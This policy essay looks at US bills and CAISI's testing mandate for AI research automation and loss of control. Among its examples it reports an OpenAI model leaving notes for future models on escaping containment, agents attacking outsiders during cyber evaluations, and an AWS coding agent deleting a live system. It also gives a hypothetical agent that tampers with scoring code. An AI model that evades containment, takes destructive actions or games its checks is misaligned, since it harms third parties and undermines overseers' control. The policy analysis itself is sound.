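A bill to give CAISI a basis in law made the most visible progress of Congress's several plans for frontier AI in 2026. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also prevent a Commerce Secretary from abolishing CAISI, which matters because the body had already been renamed and redirected once.

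The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated at most $10 million for 2026. Even IFP's cheaper plan for the institute would cost more than the bill would authorise. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire.

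Both limits would affect tests of AI research more than most other tests, because these tests need expensive computing time and machine-learning engineers, whom the companies pay extremely well. An institute with $20 million and a fixed number of experts could be legally allowed to run such tests and still not run them.

Obernolte was also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would combine the statute for CAISI with safety provisions for frontier models, monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and preemption of many state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. The safety provisions would set the federal rules and might replace California's SB 53, which already names loss of control and covers internal use. If they did replace it but covered only cyberattacks and weapons, officials would have less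 legal basis for addressing loss of control than California has now.

Trahan also co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. In August, when the White House was keeping its own framework private, she argued that the work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. A civilian agency also makes practical sense because the National Security Agency knows a great deal about hacking, whereas the American institute has tested how well agents build machine-learning models. The public is also less likely to see a score for AI research, even one as rough as those of 2024, if a spy agency runs the tests.

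The Senate Commerce Committee had its own draft, Senator Maria Cantwell had a separate framework, and more plans appeared in the House in November.

### Banning self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). As its headline indicates, the magazine thinks the listed traits would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

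The narrower ban would make the subject of these tests central to a law. It also has some support in principle from inside the industry. Giella quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". But someone could oppose "fully unconstrained" self-improvement and still accept much of the kind that companies are working on.

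A ban would need a definition that officials could apply, and the ones in use differ widely. UK AISI's definition covers only research with no human intervention. A law that used this wording would permit a laboratory where agents did 99% of the work and one employee approved each experiment without reading it. CSET's definition of AI research automation includes code autocomplete, so a ban based on it would put most software companies that build AI in violation.

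A workable rule would probably fall somewhere between, such as a limit on the share of research decisions that a company may leave to agents, or a requirement that people understand each change before it goes into the next model. Inspectors would need access to the company's records to enforce either rule. They could use a benchmark to decide which companies to inspect first, since a model that fails at AI research can't be running a laboratory, but the benchmark wouldn't show whether a company with a capable model had broken the law.

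## Whether a misuse mandate reaches loss of control through this category

Congress had passed none of these bills by December 2026, so American officials who worried about loss of control had to rely on CAISI's 2025 instructions on international competition and "demonstrable risks". An official might think these instructions are enough, because testing AI research skill for either reason already produces the evidence that someone worried about loss of control would want. This argument and the objections to it are reconstructed from the record, except where a view is attributed to a named source.

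### One score, several uses

If CAISI gave the eight-hour training task to American and Chinese models to find out which country was ahead, a colleague concerned with oversight could use the results without rerunning the test. In 2024, the British institute similarly tested whether agents could get round a shutdown and filed the results under software engineering. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make a related point about persuasion and self-replication, which matter for both misuse and loss of control, so money spent on testing them serves both purposes. AI research skill isn't among the eight properties they examined, but the same reasoning applies to it.

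The pace of AI research also matters to someone whose only job is to prevent misuse, because dangerous capabilities could arrive before the protections against them, as AISI warned in its primer. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, describes an extreme scenario in which jumps like Claude Mythos's in hacking skill happen weekly or even daily.

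A misuse mandate gives officials a reason to measure how fast AI research is going, but not how well people supervise it. Two companies could improve their models at the same speed even if one's staff checked every change to the training code and the other's checked none. An official concerned only with cyber defence would have little reason to treat them differently.

The remit may also be less restrictive than it looks. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. If a developer consents to a test of AI research skill, it is hard to see who would object that the test fell outside a list of examples. In practice the remit sets priorities for a small staff more than it limits what they may do.

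Leaving a risk unnamed gives political opponents less to attack. President Biden's 2023 order named the evasion of human control, and his successor rescinded it within fifteen months. Tests of software skill, which had a neutral heading, continued under the new administration, but probably more because they were useful for ranking Chinese models than because of the heading. The machine-learning tasks of 2024 had the same heading and still disappeared from the American centre's published work.

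Political resistance may also have weakened. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, explicitly refers to models that automate AI research. Officials who avoid the subject to prevent political conflict may be conceding more than they need to.

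### What a research score leaves out

A capability test doesn't show what a model tends to do unasked. Fist and colleagues mention a report that an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking skill, left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment measures. The contents of the notes are still unclear. If the report is right, the same tendency would be much more serious in a model that was helping to write its successor's training data, but it wouldn't change the model's score for AI research. To detect the tendency, testers would have to give an agent real research work and an opportunity to sabotage it, then review what the agent did.

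Uuk and colleagues found that tests that observe whether a model deceives people produced the most robust evidence in their review. Tests of what models know about themselves were harder to interpret, because a model may only be repeating something from its training. An official concerned with misuse has less reason to fund either kind of test, because the intent comes from the person misusing the model.

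Misuse tests sometimes accidentally reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and agents in one of UK AISI's routine cyber tests took action against real people and organisations. But testers can't tell from accidental findings how common such behaviour is, and in both cases the damage reached outsiders.

The word "demonstrable" causes another problem. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception, self-preservation and self-replication in models released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its findings to hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties, they think such evidence may be impossible to get responsibly.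 For example, nobody could responsibly release a model onto the open internet to test whether it copies itself and resists removal.

An official who waits for a demonstration of loss of control could therefore be waiting for evidence that no careful researcher will produce. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk. A mandate that names loss of control partly does this, because it establishes in advance that the subject deserves attention.

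When a model is tested also matters. UK AISI has written that a more sophisticated approach than its current one would test at intervals throughout a model's life cycle. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, reports a "significant monitoring gap" between laboratory evaluation and real use. Its example is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. No attacker was involved, and a test of coding skill would probably not have predicted what happened.

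Bollinger and colleagues also found that people check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. At an AI developer, this could happen in the months between two pre-release tests. A tester would have to observe the staff as well as the model to notice it.

The usual safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and account bans, don't help here. An engineer who asks the model to improve the code that will train its successor is an authorised user making a legitimate request that no filter should block. Useful precautions would instead include reviewing changes to training code, keeping logs that agents can't edit, restricting the agents' network access and keeping the ability to stop a run. Officials who ask only about misuse may never find out whether a company takes any of these precautions.

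Finally, an agency can drop work that no text requires. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a centre with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was out within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. A centre in that position will probably give up optional work first. But writing a risk into a text doesn't guarantee the work will last. The 2024 memorandum required tests of models that build dangerous models, and President Trump replaced it after nineteen months. A statute would be harder to undo than a memorandum or a Commerce Secretary's statement.

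### The case for restraint

Some objections apply to any wider mandate. Uuk and colleagues favour sustained investment in evaluating loss of control, but they also warn regulators against diverting limited resources from risks with stronger evidence. This is a constraint at $10 million a year, because a machine-learning engineer who spends three months on a research benchmark cannot spend that time testing models for hacking or biological risks.

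Officials could also abuse a broad mandate. "Loss of control" has no settled definition, and the Senate's testing bill would apply the term to almost any departure from instructions. With a purpose that vague and access to unreleased models, officials could make trouble for companies they disliked. According to ABC News, critics of the centre's new reporting line to the White House already worry that the government could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. One test Fist and colleagues apply to any new policy is that it shouldn't create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

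Measuring competitiveness might encourage the capability that officials meant to monitor. Suppose CAISI published a ranking of countries by their models' AI research skill. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, so it would treat a rise in the American score as a success. Developers would train their models to do well on the test, because ranking first would impress investors. A result that ought to prompt questions about supervision would go into a press release as evidence of national leadership. This is a stronger objection to leaving loss of control out of the mandate than to naming it, because officials who were also testing for loss of control would at least have to ask what a rising score meant for oversight.

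A different objection is that governments should put more effort into withstanding harm from AI than into tracking its abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study how institutions adapt to AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio.

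They take recursive self-improvement seriously, want early warning of it, and do not oppose measuring AI research skill. They object that most tests of that skill use tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved fastest, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. A government that relied on easily verified tasks could raise the alarm too soon. Their project, CRUX, tests agents on long, messy work, including original AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected frontier agents' papers.

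The argument about slow adoption is weaker inside an AI company than elsewhere. A hospital needs approvals, staff training and new procedures before it can rely on a model, whereas an AI company can give its researchers a new model the day training ends. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to delay changes in how the company works, though it may still delay the effects outside it.

Unlike any test, resilience doesn't depend on guessing the cause of an attack. A target well defended against human criminals would also have been safer from OpenAI's agents in July. Resilience would help much less if the harm began inside the developer, for example with a fault that carried over from one model to the next.

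### A powerful research model that nobody can misuse

A hypothetical case shows what difference the mandate makes. A company finishes training a model on 1 January, gives it to its own researchers the same day, and plans a public release on 1 June. By 1 May the researchers have been using the model for four months. It does better than the company's engineers on tasks like the eight-hour training run, but it adds nothing to the risk of cyberattack or biological weapons. Filters also stop customers from using it to build specialised models for either purpose. Such a model is unlikely, since research skill and hacking skill tend to improve together, but a developer could get closer to one by keeping hacking material out of the training data.

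Suppose also that developing the next generation normally takes twelve months and that the model doubles the pace. By 1 May the company has done eight months' work, and the successor will be ready on 1 July.

**Under a narrow misuse mandate**, the June 2026 order doesn't help officials, because the model falls below the threshold for hacking skill. The unpublished framework that followed in August probably doesn't help either, because it also concerned hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

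CAISI could test the model if it has an agreement with the company and the company offers access. It could justify a test of AI research skill as a study of international competition. The test would probably take place shortly before release, say from 1 May. Officials would learn that the model is excellent at AI research, harmless in the areas they worry about and well protected against misuse. They would not learn that it is already building its successor unless the company chose to tell them. They could ask, but the company could answer that its internal research has nothing to do with cyberattacks or weapons.

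With these results, the officials would have nothing to recommend, because every misuse safeguard is in place and the competition score is good news. If they were uneasy and persuaded the company to postpone the release, internal use would continue and might speed up because chips reserved for customers would be free for research.

The government has other ways to act on a model. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours. Officials can therefore act very fast, but that order controlled who could use a model, and in this case the users are the company's own researchers. If the government barred the foreign researchers, the model would keep running and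 might take over some of their work.

Under a mandate that names loss of control, officials still couldn't compel a test without a law giving them that power, but they would have a reason to ask much earlier for access and about how the company was using the model. Suppose the company agrees to a test on 1 February. Officials give the agent realistic research tasks and find that it tampers with the scoring code in 3% of them. According to the company's records, its agents make 1,000 changes a week to the code that trains and grades the successor, and staff read one change in ten. If the agents tampered as often in real work, about 30 changes a week would involve tampering, and staff would miss about 27 of them.

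The last figure is the one that would justify action. Scribner (2026) similarly writes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that the self-improvement threshold isn't dangerous by itself and that the concern is rogue agents combined with a lack of human control. Officials could recommend that people review every change to the grading code, or that the company pause the agents' access to it. They would have five months, instead of two, before the successor was ready.

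The company could still refuse, as developers can refuse UK AISI. But officials with a clear remit could tell ministers or Congress that the company had not answered a relevant question, which is harder when the question seems outside their job. Conversely, a law that made only cyber tests compulsory would guarantee officials access to the model but would not instruct them to examine what it was doing inside the company.

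California officials might find out first, because a large developer's regular summary of the risks from internal use would probably reach the state by the start of April. The summary might mention the missed changes or just give a reassuring description of the company's review process.

### What companies would report

Fist and colleagues wrote their report in response to the employees' letter. They found empirical evidence that companies are rapidly automating AI research, but found it much less certain how much this would speed up progress or what risks would follow. They propose 23 measures they think would be worthwhile even if the risks turned out to be small.

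One is for companies to publish much more about their own research. The information they want would cover most of the gaps in the hypothetical case, including:

- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed;
- how often people review or intervene in each type of task;
- how far the models in internal use are ahead of the public ones;
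- how the number of human researchers and the use of AI are changing.

The main drawback is commercial, because a rival could learn from these figures where a company was putting its chips and which methods were working. Fist and colleagues consider this manageable, since leading companies probably know most of the industry-wide facts already. They also think the public's interest in each company's automation outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. They would make exceptions for some breakthroughs that foreign competitors lack.

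They still oppose a legal duty to publish these figures, and would limit mandatory disclosure to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. GovAI would go further and require companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they allocate research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark are among the co-authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies.

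GovAI has the better argument on this point. A company that publishes voluntarily can choose a flattering measure and stop publishing when the results become awkward, and Anthropic has already removed much of the evidence from an outside assessment of its research. Compulsory reports could use common definitions, so that a figure such as "26%" meant the same thing at every company. Confidential reports to a government agency would also reduce the commercial cost, although the public would have to trust the agency.

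Two bills would require some of this reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a model in purely internal use that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. "When unprompted" could exclude almost everything companies do now. The model in the hypothetical case builds its successor because engineers told it to, so the company could argue that it has nothing to report. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix this, but it would also lead to many more reports about routine work.

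State law also leaves gaps. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's act nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attacks.

### A larger centre, with people inside the companies

Fist and colleagues treat the Institute for Progress's earlier figure of $84 million a year for CAISI, with a staff of 184, as a minimum. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. By ABC News' figures, $84 million would give CAISI about as much funding as the British institute.

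A rough estimate shows why tests of AI research need that kind of money. Epoch AI let each agent use 3,000 hours of computing on one research problem. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, one attempt costs $9,000. Ten attempts by each of five models would cost $450,000 per problem, so a benchmark of 20 problems would cost $9 million, nearly all of the centre's present allocation. Paying human experts to attempt the same problems would add to the cost.

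Officials would need more than money to learn how a company uses its models, so Fist and colleagues also want CAISI to place staff inside the frontier companies to follow major research projects and internal deployments. GovAI proposes embedded auditors for much the same purpose. On-site staff could check whether engineers read the changes they approve, but they might also adopt the company's views or hope to work for it. Fist and colleagues would also let CAISI pay companies for priority safety work, for example by subsidising the computing that alignment teams use. CAISI would then be funding a company's safety work and judging its results, and it would need to keep the two roles separate.

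CAISI would also write guidelines on managing rapid growth in AI capability. The guidelines would specify the level of risk at which an AI system should stop doing automated research, how much human oversight such research needs, and how to divide resources between capability and safety. If a company passed a threshold, the government would consider incentives to move chips and researchers into safety work, defences for society or ordinary products. Fist and colleagues stress that they are not recommending this step now, but they want government and industry to have a plan for it before it is needed.

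Drafting guidelines would take few resources compared with testing, and CAISI might not need a new law to start. The hard part is deciding where to set the thresholds. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A guideline based on a benchmark score would treat a closely supervised model and an unsupervised one alike. A threshold based on unreviewed changes to training code would track the danger more closely, but only someone with access to the company's records could apply it.

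GovAI's list also includes stronger controls, such as a speed limit on capability growth, research on isolated computer networks, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. These would slow legitimate research and could put companies that obeyed them behind foreign rivals that didn't. Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to invest in verification technology, so that countries could check each other's compliance with a future agreement. The technology would take years to develop and might not work, but a domestic limit would be hard to sustain without it.

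### How long transparency can come first

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks efforts to address loss of control should start with transparency laws. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, he reasons that disclosure would produce the evidence for later, more binding rules, while overly prescriptive laws passed too early could amount to "safety theater". The article objects that he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time to collect evidence, debate it and pass a second law.

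New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it, which supports the worry about timing. CAISI could move faster by changing its own agreements. When a model enters internal use, months before release, CAISI could ask each developer what share of its experiments agents run and what share of the agents' changes a person reads. A developer could decline to answer, but CAISI could ask without waiting for Congress to act.
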